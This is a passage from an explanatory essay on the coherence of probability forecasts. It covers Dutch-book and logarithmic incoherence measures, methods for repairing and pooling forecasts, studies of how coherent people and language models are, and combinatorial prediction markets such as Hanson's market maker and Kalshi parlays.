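Andrews and Sarkar give a subtler example, in which a language model forecast a stock's return for the next day. It gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to a return in either range. The last number should have been the sum of the first two, 0.7833. If the probabilities are used as prices for bets that pay 1, buying a third of each of the first two bets and selling a third of the last earns 0.0111 whatever the stock does.

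Someone with coherent beliefs who rounds to whole percentages changes no answer by more than 0.005, so a distance L above that needs another explanation. Adding questions can raise L but cannot lower it, so comparisons between forecasters are fair only if they answered the same set.

Andrews and Sarkar apply the measure to unconditional events, but the program can include called-off bets. A called-off bet on X given O at 0.25 gains 0.75 in rows where both O and X happen, loses 0.25 where O happens without X, and changes nothing where O doesn't happen. With this bet included, the largest guaranteed profit for Eli's three answers is about 0.017 per unit staked. However, the distance for a conditional probability is now multiplied by the probability of its condition. If O had a 0.01 chance, an error of 0.5 in P(X|O) would count as 0.005, no more than the rounding error in a marginal probability.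 A panel that asks about unlikely conditions should therefore also compare the conditional probabilities themselves.

Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that this test uses everything coherence implies for the answers given, so no further check of the same answers can find a contradiction it missed. Computing time grows only moderately with the number of rows and events, but each question can double the number of rows, so a long list of questions may be too large to test at once. An organizer can then test smaller groups of questions, but may miss a contradiction that appears only in the whole set.

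### A logarithmic measure

Andrews and Sarkar's measure gives a gap of 0.01 the same weight at every probability. But moving from 0.50 to 0.51 barely changes a forecast, while moving from 0.001 to 0.011 makes the estimated probability of a catastrophe eleven times as high. The measure that Paleka and colleagues use gives more weight to the second gap.

One test treats the stated probabilities as the opening prices of a market maker that adjusts its prices as people trade. A trader who moves the price of an event from a to p earns ln(p/a) if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − a)) if it doesn't. V is the largest profit a trader can guarantee by moving the prices to coherent ones.

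Suppose someone gives X a probability of a and its opposite a probability of b. The trader moves the two prices to p and 1 − p, and earns

ln(p/a) + ln(p/(1 − b)) if X happens

ln((1 − p)/(1 − a)) + ln((1 − p)/b) if it doesn't.

The guaranteed profit is largest when the two amounts are equal. Solving for p and substituting it back gives

V = −2 ln[√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)].

The numbers a and 1 − b are two estimates of the same probability. If they agree, the square roots add up to 1 and V is zero. The formula for the product rule has the same form, with P(O) × P(X|O) and the stated P(O and X) as the two estimates. The bet on X given O scores zero if O does not happen.

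| P(X) | P(not X) | P(X) implied by the second answer | Profit per unit staked, L | Logarithmic measure, V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.005 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.057 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0045 | 0.0047 |

For a small gap d near probability p, V is approximately d² / (4p(1 − p)). Dividing by p(1 − p) gives a gap more weight near 0 and 1, where a small change in price is a large proportional change in the odds. Squaring the gap gives small errors less weight, so a gap one-tenth the size makes V about one-hundredth as large.

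Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if V is 0.01 or more, roughly the value in the first row of the table. They allow some tolerance because a forecaster who says 48 percent one day and 50 percent the next can still be useful. But this tolerance is too generous for forecasts of catastrophe. The two answers in the last row pass even though one puts the risk at 1 in 1,000 and the other at 1 in 100. A panel that asks about extinction would need a stricter limit, or a separate rule about the ratio between answers.

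Paleka and colleagues also apply V to one rule at a time, which makes some checks easy to pass. Someone who answers 0.5 to every question satisfies the rule for opposites and the rule for weighted averages, but violates the product rule because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

### Repairing an incoherent forecast

Eli is the best person to repair his own answers. McCaslin and colleagues took this approach by asking forecasters to revise contradictory answers. If Eli is unavailable, an analyst can move his answers to the nearest coherent set, but the result depends on which answers the analyst trusts and how they measure distance. In the table, P(O) is held fixed at 0.5.

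| Method | P(X) | P(X given O) | P(X given not O) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eli's own answers | 0.300 | 0.250 | 0.160 |
| Keep both conditional probabilities | 0.205 | 0.250 | 0.160 |
| Keep P(X), move the others equally | 0.300 | 0.345 | 0.255 |
| Smallest total of squared changes | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.192 |
| Smallest largest change | 0.253 | 0.298 | 0.208 |

The repaired P(X) ranges from 0.205 to 0.30, so the analyst's choice of method can change Eli's forecast by almost a third. The difference between the two conditional probabilities is 0.09 in every row, because each method moves both by the same amount. The repairs therefore preserve Eli's view of the link between restrictions and catastrophe, and differ only in the overall level of risk.

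If an analyst has reason to trust one answer more than the others, they can give it a larger weight, so that changing it adds more to the distance. Eli may have spent an hour on P(X) and a minute on each conditional probability, which would favor P(X). Or he may have found "if a government restricts a release" easier to picture than the whole range of futures, which would favor the conditional probability. The analyst has to judge which answer deserves more weight, because the mathematics doesn't determine it.

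Each proper scoring rule has a matching distance, which is the squared difference for the Brier score. Predd and colleagues show that moving an incoherent set of forecasts for unconditional events to the nearest coherent set by that distance improves the total score in every outcome, by at least the distance moved. In the earlier example, changing 0.5 and 0.6 to 0.45 and 0.55 is a squared distance of 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005, and the Brier score improves by the same amount.

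Correcting a forecast with the distance that matches one score can make it much worse under another. Suppose a forecaster considers the worst AI-driven event of 2031 to 2035 and gives a 0.7 chance that it kills nobody, 0.6 that it kills between 1 and 49 people, and 0.05 that it kills at least 50. Exactly one of these must be true, so the probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.35. The nearest coherent forecast by squared distance is 0.55, 0.45 and 0. It improves the Brier score whichever outcome occurs, but its logarithmic penalty is infinite if the event kills at least 50 people. The distance that matches the logarithmic score gives about 0.54, 0.43 and 0.026. It is safer for rare catastrophes because it does not reduce their probability to zero.

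Paleka and colleagues reconcile two answers to the same question by averaging their log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). For risks of 0.001 and 0.01, this gives a probability of 0.0032, while the ordinary average is 0.0055.

An analyst should reconcile all the related answers together. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster who gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. Reconciling each answer only with the next changes the first two to about 0.55 and 0.65, which still contradict each other.

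In an experiment on a language model, repair did not reliably make forecasts more accurate. This is consistent with Predd and colleagues' theorem, because the theorem covers the total score for all the repaired answers and the experiment scored only the answer to the original question. Lowering P(X) from 0.5 to 0.45 makes that forecast worse if X happens. The total improves only because the forecast for "not X" improves by more than the forecast for X worsens.

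### Coherent forecasters can be badly wrong

Andrews and Sarkar note that someone who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150 percent is coherent. So is someone who gives catastrophe a probability of zero in every row of the joint distribution, or a probability of one in every row.

A pass is also weak evidence that a forecaster's beliefs fit together if the forecaster worked out the last answer from the others. If Eli had calculated P(X) from his conditional probabilities and P(O), he would have passed the weighted-average test even if all three numbers were guesses. Spreading related questions out and hiding the implied totals gives organizers a better measure of how well a person's beliefs fit together. If they mainly want a usable joint distribution, it is better to group the questions and show the totals, which help people correct themselves.

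Coherence tests also cannot settle a disagreement between two coherent forecasters. Predd and colleagues proved that if two coherent forecasts differ, each scores better than the other in at least one possible outcome. Ana and Ben disagree about how likely a restriction is, but both pass every test here. Only evidence about what governments do can show whose forecast is better.

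## How coherent are people, panels and language models?

Joint forecasts depend on questions that combine two events, and people often violate the rules of probability when they answer such questions. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) report questioning 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the same suspension would occur. The second probability cannot be higher than the first, because it requires an invasion as well as the suspension. But the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.47 percent for both events together and 0.14 percent for the suspension alone.

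No forecaster saw both questions, so the experiment doesn't show that any one of them was incoherent. It does show that an organizer who asks one group a plain question and another group a more detailed version can get inconsistent answers. The second group might rate a catastrophe that follows a restriction on AI as more likely than the first group rates a catastrophe of any kind, because the restriction gives them the start of a story about how it could happen.

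Many people make the same mistake when they see both questions. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of the men in a Canadian health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure cannot exceed the first, but 65 percent of the students gave a higher figure for it. Small changes to the questions reduced the error in other groups of students.

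| What the students estimated | Share who gave the overlap a higher figure |
| --- | --- |
| Percentages of the men surveyed | 65 percent |
| Percentages, including the percentage over 55 | 31 percent |
| Numbers out of 100 men | 25 percent |
| Numbers out of 100 men, including the number over 55 | 11 percent |

Tversky and Kahneman think that the conditional probability, here the share of men over 55 who had had a heart attack, comes to mind more easily and pulls the estimate of the overlap towards it. When they asked another group for this conditional probability, the average answer was 59 percent. The students who had made the error gave an average of 45 percent for the overlap, so they had not simply answered the conditional question instead. Someone estimating P(O and X) may drift towards P(X|O) in the same way, and in Ana's table P(X|O) is twice as large.

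According to the blog post *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many of these biases disappear when people think in frequencies instead of probabilities. The table only partly supports this, since a quarter of the students still made the error with frequencies alone. But Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors, so the 65 percent is not an estimate of how often people contradict themselves in general. A panel can use both changes by asking for O, X and their overlap together, as counts out of 1,000 imagined futures.

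### Giving coherent forecasters more weight

If coherent people are also more accurate, an organizer can improve a group forecast by giving them more weight. The method starts by repairing each person's answers. In *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew traces this step to Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi, who proposed in 2006 that an analyst should change incoherent answers as little as possible. The size of the change then measures how incoherent the person was. One common rule turns it into a weight:

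w = e^(−βd),

where d is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and β sets how severely the rule penalizes incoherence.

Ana's answers need no repair, so her weight is 1. Eli's three answers are 0.078 away from the nearest coherent set if P(O) stays at 0.5. His weight is 0.46 if β is 10, and only 0.0004 if β is 100. With β at 10, the weighted average of Ana's P(X) of 0.205 and Eli's repaired P(X) of 0.237 is 0.215. Equal weights would give 0.221.

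Predd and colleagues developed a method of this kind in *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008). Their method also let experts skip questions, and it improved group forecasts about sports and the economy. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (2011) applied another version to nearly half a million estimates from about 16,000 people about the 2008 US presidential election. Karvetski and colleagues' method in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013) improved on a plain average by up to 30 percent.

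In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues reanalyzed two sets of experiments to find out when weighting works. In one, 58 students gave probabilities for related statements, such as that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. In the other, 2,858 people received some statistics about two invented species of turtle and estimated the rest, including conditional probabilities such as the chance that a turtle with a certain gene belonged to a certain species. The researchers repaired everyone's answers first, so that any further gain came from the weights alone. The weights reduced the average error by up to 21 percent for the statements and up to 38 percent for the turtles. Both figures are the best among many combinations of group size and weighting rule, so a panel should expect a smaller gain.

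Coherence was associated with accuracy in both tasks, but for different reasons. In the turtle task, anyone who applied the rules of probability correctly got answers that were both coherent and right. A student can't use those rules to work out who landed on the moon first, but one who knows it was Armstrong will give coherent answers without trying. The weights worked better when related statements were far apart in the questionnaire, because students who didn't know the answer then found it harder to make their numbers add up. This made coherence a better sign of knowledge.

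Forecasting an AI catastrophe is not much like either task, because no calculation produces P(X) and nobody knows the answer the way a student knows about Armstrong. A warm-up quiz would probably not identify the best forecasters either, since students' coherence on other topics poorly predicted their accuracy on questions like the one about the moon landing.

Strong weights can also favor people who are coherent but inaccurate, though milder weights limit this problem. Four participants in the turtle experiments answered 0.5 to every question, which was coherent but wrong by about 0.25 on average. When Collins and colleagues used the strongest weights, some groups of 100 did slightly worse than groups of 25, because a larger group was more likely to include one of these four.

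### Medians of coherent answers

A panel's published numbers may be incoherent even if every member is coherent. Suppose three members give these sets of forecasts, each of which satisfies the weighted-average rule.

| | P(O) | P(X given O) | P(X given not O) | P(X) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First member | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Second member | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Third member | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
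| Median | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.367 | 0.367 | 0.153 |

According to the medians, the chance of catastrophe is 0.1 with a restriction, 0.1 without one, and 0.18 overall. No probability of a restriction makes these numbers consistent. The means are also inconsistent, but in the opposite direction. The second member's 0.9 for P(X|O) counts in full towards the mean of P(X|O), but it adds only 0.09 to that member's P(X) because the member thinks a restriction is unlikely.

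The medians of a panel's forecasts stay coherent for some sets of questions. If every member thinks a restriction by 2028 is no more likely than one by 2030, the medians keep that order, and the medians for an event and its opposite always add up to 1. But with three or more possible outcomes, the medians may not add up to 1. If three members each give 0.6 to a different outcome and 0.2 to the other two, all three medians are 0.2, so they add up to 0.6.

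### Two ways to pool joint distributions

A linear pool avoids these contradictions because it is always coherent if its members are. The organizer averages the members' joint distributions row by row, then calculates all the other numbers from that average. For the three members above, the pooled P(X) is 0.153 overall, and it is the same with or without a restriction.

It can, however, contain a link between events that no member believes in. Suppose that one member gives O a probability of 0.8 and X a probability of 0.4, that another gives 0.2 and 0.1, and that both think the events are independent. Their probabilities for the overlap are 0.32 and 0.02, so in the pool

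P(O and X) = (0.32 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.17

P(X|O) = 0.17 / 0.5 = 0.34,

although P(X) is only 0.25. The link appears because the member who expects a restriction also expects a catastrophe. If a restriction happens, the first member will have forecast it better, and the pool shifts towards that member's 0.4. This is reasonable for someone who wants to predict X and doesn't know which member to trust. But it is no evidence that restrictions affect the risk. An AI panel could easily produce such a link, since members who are worried about AI may expect both more regulation and more disasters.

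A linear pool can even reverse a belief that all members share. In the next example, both members think a restriction goes with a lower risk of catastrophe.

| | P(O) | P(X given O) | P(X given not O) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First member | 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Second member | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Linear pool | 0.50 | 0.316 | 0.184 |
| Geometric pool | 0.50 | 0.165 | 0.252 |

In the linear pool, the risk is about 70 percent higher with a restriction than without one. A geometric pool keeps the direction that the members agree on. For two members, the organizer multiplies their probabilities for each row, takes the square root, and rescales the rows so that they add up to 1. The log-odds of each conditional probability are then the average of the members' log-odds, so if every member thinks the risk is lower with a restriction, it is lower in the pool too. The method also preserves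 independence, giving 0.214 for both P(X) and P(X|O) for the two members who thought O and X were independent.

But geometric pooling can distort the overall risk. The first two members in the table of medians both put P(X) at 0.18, yet their geometric pool puts it at 0.5. Both members give 0.09 to each of the two rows with a catastrophe. The first gives 0.81 to a restriction without a catastrophe and 0.01 to neither, while the second gives 0.01 and 0.81. The geometric mean of 0.81 and 0.01 is also 0.09, so all four rows are equal and each becomes 0.25 when they are rescaled to sum to 1. A geometric pool also gives zero to any row that a single member has ruled out.

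An organizer should test each member's answers before pooling them, because averaging can hide contradictions. If one member gives 0.5 to X and 0.6 to its opposite, and another gives 0.5 and 0.4, both members are incoherent, but their averages are a coherent 0.5 and 0.5. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, examines when it matters whether the analyst makes the answers coherent before or after averaging them. In this example the order makes no difference if the analyst moves the answers to the nearest coherent values, measured by squared distance.

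After that test, a linear pool is a sensible source for the overall probability of each event. The organizer should also publish each member's own P(X|O) and P(X|not O), so that readers can see whether the members believe in the link between O and X that appears in the pool.

### Language models

Language models differ much more in coherence than in accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar elicited 365,100 probabilities from 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. For each of 100 stock-date pairs, they gave the models 60 days of returns and asked how likely each of 14 overlapping events was the next day, such as a small rise, a large fall or any rise. They asked each question in a separate session, as if it came from a different user.

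The guaranteed profit per unit staked averaged 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The largest change needed to make a set of answers coherent therefore averaged 0.2 percentage points for the first model and 20 for the second. Brier scores, which measure accuracy, varied only from 0.197 to 0.216. The more coherent models were still usually the more accurate ones, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy. The accuracy ranking is less certain than the coherence ranking, because some models may have seen the actual returns during training.

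In further experiments, GPT-OSS-120B's answers became less coherent when questions joined two events. When Andrews and Sarkar added 16 questions about two stocks at once, the average profit rose by 0.0024, more than the model's whole score on the simpler questions. To rule out an effect of the longer list, they also compared sets of equal size, with four questions about single events and four about joint ones. In some sets, the four joint events made up one of the single events, as "O and X" and "O without X" make up O. Those sets were less coherent, by 0.0010 for two stocks and by 0.0021 for two days.

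Answers also became less coherent when the prompt included a recent headline about the company, or a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70 percent. Incoherence rose most, about tenfold, when the user remarked that they felt optimistic or had a gut feeling of 70 percent. Asking each question five times helped little, because 95 percent of the answers were the same every time. But when the model received all 14 questions in one prompt, the incoherence almost disappeared. For C, O and X, an organizer should therefore ask a model for all eight rows at once.

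All of this evidence concerns daily stock returns, mostly for the next day. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about single days two, five and ten years ahead, its answers were more than three times as incoherent as its next-day forecasts. Model forecasts for the 2030s may therefore also be less coherent than the next-day results suggest.

A model can also be well calibrated and still be incoherent. Calibration, the usual standard of reliability, means that events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, found that models gave lower confidence to logically easier questions 31 percent of the time. Common methods of improving calibration left these contradictions unchanged.

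Some evidence suggests that models are more coherent internally than in what they write. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, estimated probabilities from the internal states of 12 models for statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. The typical change needed to make these probabilities coherent was only 0.015 to 0.062. But the researchers had trained their measuring tool on examples labeled true, false or neither, so part of the coherence may come from the tool. The statements also concerned known facts, which are easier than forecasts.

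### Why coherence can predict accuracy without causing it

In 2024, Paleka and colleagues found that coherence was connected to accuracy in forecasters built on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On questions from Metaculus and Manifold Markets, violations of the product rule for conditional probabilities correlated at 0.92 with the Brier score. On questions written from news articles, the correlation was 0.71. Other checks were much less informative. For the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1, the correlation was 0.60 on the first set of questions and −0.36 on the second. The 0.92 is the highest of 40 correlations, from ten checks on two sets of questions with two measures, so it probably overstates the connection. Still, the product rule had a correlation of at least 0.69 in all four comparisons.

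Paleka and colleagues then tried to improve the forecasts of a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, by making them consistent. Their program asked the model related questions and replaced its answers with coherent ones, in up to four rounds. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules the program enforced, but not reliably more accurate or more consistent on other rules.

These results are compatible because the same ability can produce both coherence and accuracy. Stronger models give forecasts that are more accurate and less contradictory, so the two are correlated across models. Repairing contradictions in one model's answers adds no information about the world, but improving a model's accuracy can make it more coherent. Andrews describes a 2025 study in which Chandak and colleagues trained a model on the outcomes of real events. Its contradictions became smaller, although the training did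 not reward consistency.

Incoherence also sets a minimum on a forecaster's error. The true probabilities are coherent, so they must be at least as far from the forecaster's answers as the nearest coherent forecast is. Mistral Small 3.2's worst answer in each set was therefore wrong by at least 20 percentage points on average, whatever the true probabilities were. For GPT-OSS-120B, the minimum is only 0.2 points, but its real errors could be far larger, because even a perfectly coherent forecast can be inaccurate.

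Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, improved both accuracy and consistency. Their initial forecaster used GPT-5.1 and a news search. For each question, another model wrote roughly six related ones, such as its opposite or a version with a stricter threshold. The forecaster answered the original and related questions separately and gave reasons. A smaller model then read all these answers and reasons and revised the probabilities. The researchers had trained this model to be accurate, be consistent and stay close to the original forecasts, with roughly equal weight on each.

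On 1,587 questions from mid-2026, the trained model reduced the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138. The table compares it with other methods. The last column shows violations of the rule that the probabilities of exclusive outcomes sum to 1.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained model | −9.3 percent | −86 percent |
| Trained without a reward for consistency | −9.7 percent | −52 percent |
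| Trained on the probabilities without the reasons | −2.7 percent | −82 percent |
| Trained on ten answers to the same question, without related questions | −8.9 percent | −58 percent |
| Average of ten runs, no training | −6.6 percent | −42 percent |
| Move to the nearest coherent forecast | −2.8 percent | −100 percent |
| Ask GPT-5.1 to make the answers consistent | +4.0 percent | −100 percent |

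The two methods that removed every contradiction had little effect on accuracy or reduced it. The trained model was just as accurate without the reward for consistency, which mainly reduced contradictions. Ten answers to the same question worked almost as well as answers to related questions, but the model lost most of its advantage when it could not read the forecaster's reasons. Its accuracy therefore came mainly from learning to weigh those reasons.

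Andrews proposes using the guaranteed profit from a Dutch book as a training penalty, but only alongside other training signals. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model might learn to pass consistency checks without forecasting any better. Yuan and colleagues' training did not cover conditional probabilities, so their results don't show whether a model can learn to keep P(X|O) consistent with P(O) and P(X).

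## How can a market price every combination, and do real prices fit together?

The people and language models in the last section mostly answered related questions separately, so somebody had to repair the contradictions afterward. In a combinatorial market, a program calculates every price from one joint distribution and updates that distribution after each trade, so the prices of C, O, X and all their combinations always fit together. Most real exchanges run a separate market for each question and rely on traders to notice when two prices conflict.

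### Called-off bets

A called-off bet on X given O has a fair price of P(X|O), or 0.25 in Ana's table. On an exchange that doesn't offer such bets, a trader can make the same bet by buying two ordinary contracts for a total of 25 cents, one that pays $1 if O and X both happen and one that returns the 25 cents if O doesn't happen.

Such pairs tie up traders' money. *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Sun, Hanson and colleagues, 2012) describes a trader who bets on one event under many conditions, only one of which can come true. A simple exchange holds the full price of every bet until one does, even though it will have to refund nearly all of them. The paper's solution is to track what each trader would own in every possible outcome, and to allow any trade that leaves none of these totals below zero.

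### Hanson's market maker

A bet normally needs someone to take the other side. With eight combinations, and far more in a larger market, most bets would find nobody. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed that a program called a market maker should always offer to trade, and devised the logarithmic market scoring rule to set its prices. For each row i of the joint distribution, let qᵢ be the number of contracts the program has sold that pay $1 if that row comes true. The price of row i, as Pennock and Xia (2011), in *Price Updating in Combinatorial Prediction Markets with Bayesian Networks*, write it, is

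pᵢ = e^(qᵢ/b) / Σⱼ e^(qⱼ/b).

The price of a row rises as people buy it, and the prices always add up to 1. To price an event, the program adds the prices of the rows in which the event happens. The market's sponsor chooses b, and a larger b makes it take more money to move a price.

Traders can think in probabilities and leave the contracts to the program. Someone who moves the price of row i from pᵢ to pᵢ′ ends up with

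b × ln(pᵢ′ / pᵢ)

if that row comes true, which is a loss if they had lowered its price. This is b times the improvement in the logarithmic score, so traders expect to earn most by moving the prices to what they believe.

The program can lose only a limited amount of money. Suppose every row starts at 1/8. Ana raises the row that later comes true to 0.2, and Ben then raises it to 0.5. The program owes them a total of b ln(0.2/0.125) + b ln(0.5/0.2), which equals b ln(0.5/0.125), the same as if one person had made the whole move. No price can exceed 1, so the program can lose at most b ln 8, or about 2.08b, however many people trade. A sponsor willing to lose $10,000 can set b at about $4,800. If the market opened at the prices in Ana's table instead, the limit would be 3.61b, because her least likely row would start at 0.027.

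### One trade, step by step

Suppose trading has brought the prices to those in Ana's table, and a trader named Fay thinks catastrophe is more likely after a restriction than the market implies. She raises P(X|O) from 0.25 to 0.30. The program multiplies the two rows with both O and X by 0.30/0.25 and the two rows with O but not X by 0.70/0.75, and leaves the other four rows unchanged.

| Combination | Price before | Price after | Fay's result |
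| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C, O and X | 0.098 | 0.118 | +0.182b |
| C and O, no X | 0.262 | 0.245 | −0.069b |
| O and X, no C | 0.027 | 0.032 | +0.182b |
| O only | 0.113 | 0.105 | −0.069b |
| The four rows without O | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |

P(O) stays at 0.5, so P(X) rises to 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.23. Fay has in effect made a called-off bet. With b at $4,800, she gains $875 if a restriction and a catastrophe both happen, loses $331 if there is a restriction but no catastrophe, and breaks even if there is no restriction.

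Another trader could bring P(X) to the same 0.23 with an unconditional bet on catastrophe. The program would then scale up all four rows that contain X. P(X|O) would rise to 0.279, P(X|not O) from 0.16 to 0.181, and P(O) would rise slightly to 0.503. The price of X would be the same after either trade, but the other prices would show whether the trader expected more danger after a restriction or more danger in general.

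If Fay also trades to raise P(X|not O) from 0.16 to 0.20, she could lose another 0.049b. But she can't lose both bets, because O either happens or doesn't. Under the rule that Sun and colleagues propose, she needs only 0.069b to cover both bets, rather than the sum of 0.118b.

### When there are too many combinations

To price an event exactly, the program may have to add up a very large number of rows. Earlier systems listed every row, which limited them to about 20 related yes-or-no questions, according to Sun and colleagues. Pennock and Xia give the example of the American college basketball tournament, in which 64 teams play 63 games and there are about 9.2 × 10¹⁸ possible combinations of results. Exact pricing under Hanson's rule is "#P-hard" in general, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem where each solution is easy to check. Computer scientists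 doubt that a fast method exists for every case.

Bayesian networks help because the program can store small tables for groups of linked questions. Suppose the network has arrows from C to O and from O to X, but none from C to X. The program then needs one table for C and O and one for O and X. To price the combination of all three, it calculates

P(C and O) × P(O and X) / P(O) = 0.36 × 0.125 / 0.5 = 0.09.

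Thirty questions in a chain like this need 29 tables of four numbers each, while the full joint distribution has more than a billion rows. The saving depends on the groups staying small. If twenty of the questions all depend directly on one another, their table alone has about a million rows.

The network also limits what people can trade. A bet that C and X will both happen would create a direct link between them, which neither table can record. Pennock and Xia worked out which bets a network can accept without changing its structure. An operator has to refuse the other bets, approximate them or add an arrow. Refusing the bet on C and X would stop Ana from expressing her belief that concentration raises the risk of catastrophe by some route other than oversight. That belief is why the exact price of her first row is 0.098 rather than 0.09.

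The George Mason team used combinatorial trading in two public forecasting markets, DAGGRE and its successor SciCast, with funding from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. In 2012, Sun and colleagues described what they believed was the first published implementation of a combinatorial market based on Bayesian networks. Their program used the same network structure for prices and for each trader's holdings. *Trade-based Asset Model using Dynamic Junction Tree for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Sun, Laskey and colleagues, 2014) describes a method that saved more time and memory by storing a trader's holdings only for the questions that person had bet on. This work showed that such a market can run, but its tests of speed and memory cannot show whether trading on links between questions makes forecasts more accurate.

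### Learning the links from trades

The operator of a Bayesian network has to decide in advance which questions are linked. Rana, Nadkarni and colleagues (2026), in *ParlayMarket*, propose a market maker that learns the links from parlays, which are bets that several events will all happen. It stores one number θ for each event and one number W for each pair:

P(x) ∝ exp(Σᵢ θᵢxᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ Wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ),

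where xᵢ is 1 if event i happens and 0 if it doesn't. A positive W makes two events more likely to occur together. Twenty events need 20 + 190 = 210 numbers, compared with 1,048,575 for an unrestricted joint distribution. After each trade, the program adjusts these numbers towards the probability that the trade implies, which changes the prices of all related bets as well.

Ana's marginals and pairwise overlaps allow the probability of C, O and X together to be anywhere between 0.066 and 0.125. This formula selects the joint distribution that fits them with the fewest added assumptions. It gives 0.099, very close to her 0.098. The formula would do badly for someone who thinks a restriction lowers the risk when ownership is concentrated and raises it otherwise, because under the formula a restriction changes the log-odds of catastrophe by the same amount in both cases.

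Rana and colleagues show that, under their assumptions about trading, ParlayMarket's expected loss while it learns the links between events grows at most with the square of the number of events. After that, it keeps losing a small amount to informed traders in each round. This is much cheaper than running a separate market maker for every combination, because the number of combinations grows exponentially. ParlayMarket needs less computation than Hanson's rule applied to the full joint distribution, but it doesn't save money by comparison. The loss limit under Hanson's rule for n yes-or-no questions is b ln 2ⁿ, or about 0.69 × b × n.

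The program needs people to trade combinations. In simulations where informed traders bet only on single events, it lost more than a set of independent market makers did, because the prices of single events give little information about how the events are linked. In an AI market, heavy trading on C, O and X separately could therefore reveal almost nothing about P(X|O).

### Combinations on Kalshi

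Kalshi, a regulated American exchange for bets on events, has offered combinations since September 2025. A customer chooses the events, and dealers quote a price on request. Legal Sports Report found that combinations grew from under 1 percent of Kalshi's sports trading in the first two weeks to 20 percent in one week of March 2026, when people traded $579 million of them. Each combination is in effect its own market, and nothing makes the dealers base their quotes on a shared joint distribution.

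Rana and colleagues found that, in markets of similar size, the gap between buying and selling prices averaged 11.89 cents for combinations and 5.12 cents for single events, on contracts that pay $1. They also asked for quotes on 33 pairs that joined a basketball result with a tennis result. The two results are almost unrelated, so the fair price of each pair is close to the product of the separate prices, but every quote was higher. Thirteen quotes were above the price of the less likely event alone, although two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all.

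No sensible buyer would accept those 13 quotes, because the less likely event alone costs less and pays out whenever the combination does. The quotes probably last because they are dealers' selling prices. To profit from them, a trader would have to sell the combination at the same price, but dealers pay much less for it. A wide spread between buying and selling prices can therefore contain a price that breaks the rules of probability without giving anyone a Dutch book.

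The prices people actually paid were better. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) examined 12,639 trades on combinations of results from different games. When these trades were made, prices for the single games were well calibrated.

| Events in the combination | Median price paid, relative to the product |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 1.22 |
| 11 | 1.31 |

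These trades on small combinations look fairer than the quotes Rana and colleagues collected, perhaps because customers turned down the bad quotes. Moshrefi also found that combinations priced at 30 cents won only about 24 percent of the time. That is hard to reconcile with fair prices for small combinations, but the trades cover just 15 days and many depend on the same games, so a few unexpected results could account for much of the shortfall. The markup is clearer for combinations of ten or more events, although the samples are small. Someone who read the price of such a combination as its joint probability would overestimate that probability by a fifth or more.

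All of this evidence comes from sport. In June 2026, Polymarket, a large exchange that settles trades on a blockchain, had no tool of its own for building combinations, according to a guide cited in *LOPMM* (2026), a proposal for another market maker of this kind. Anyone who wanted to bet on O and X together would first need an exchange to list both.

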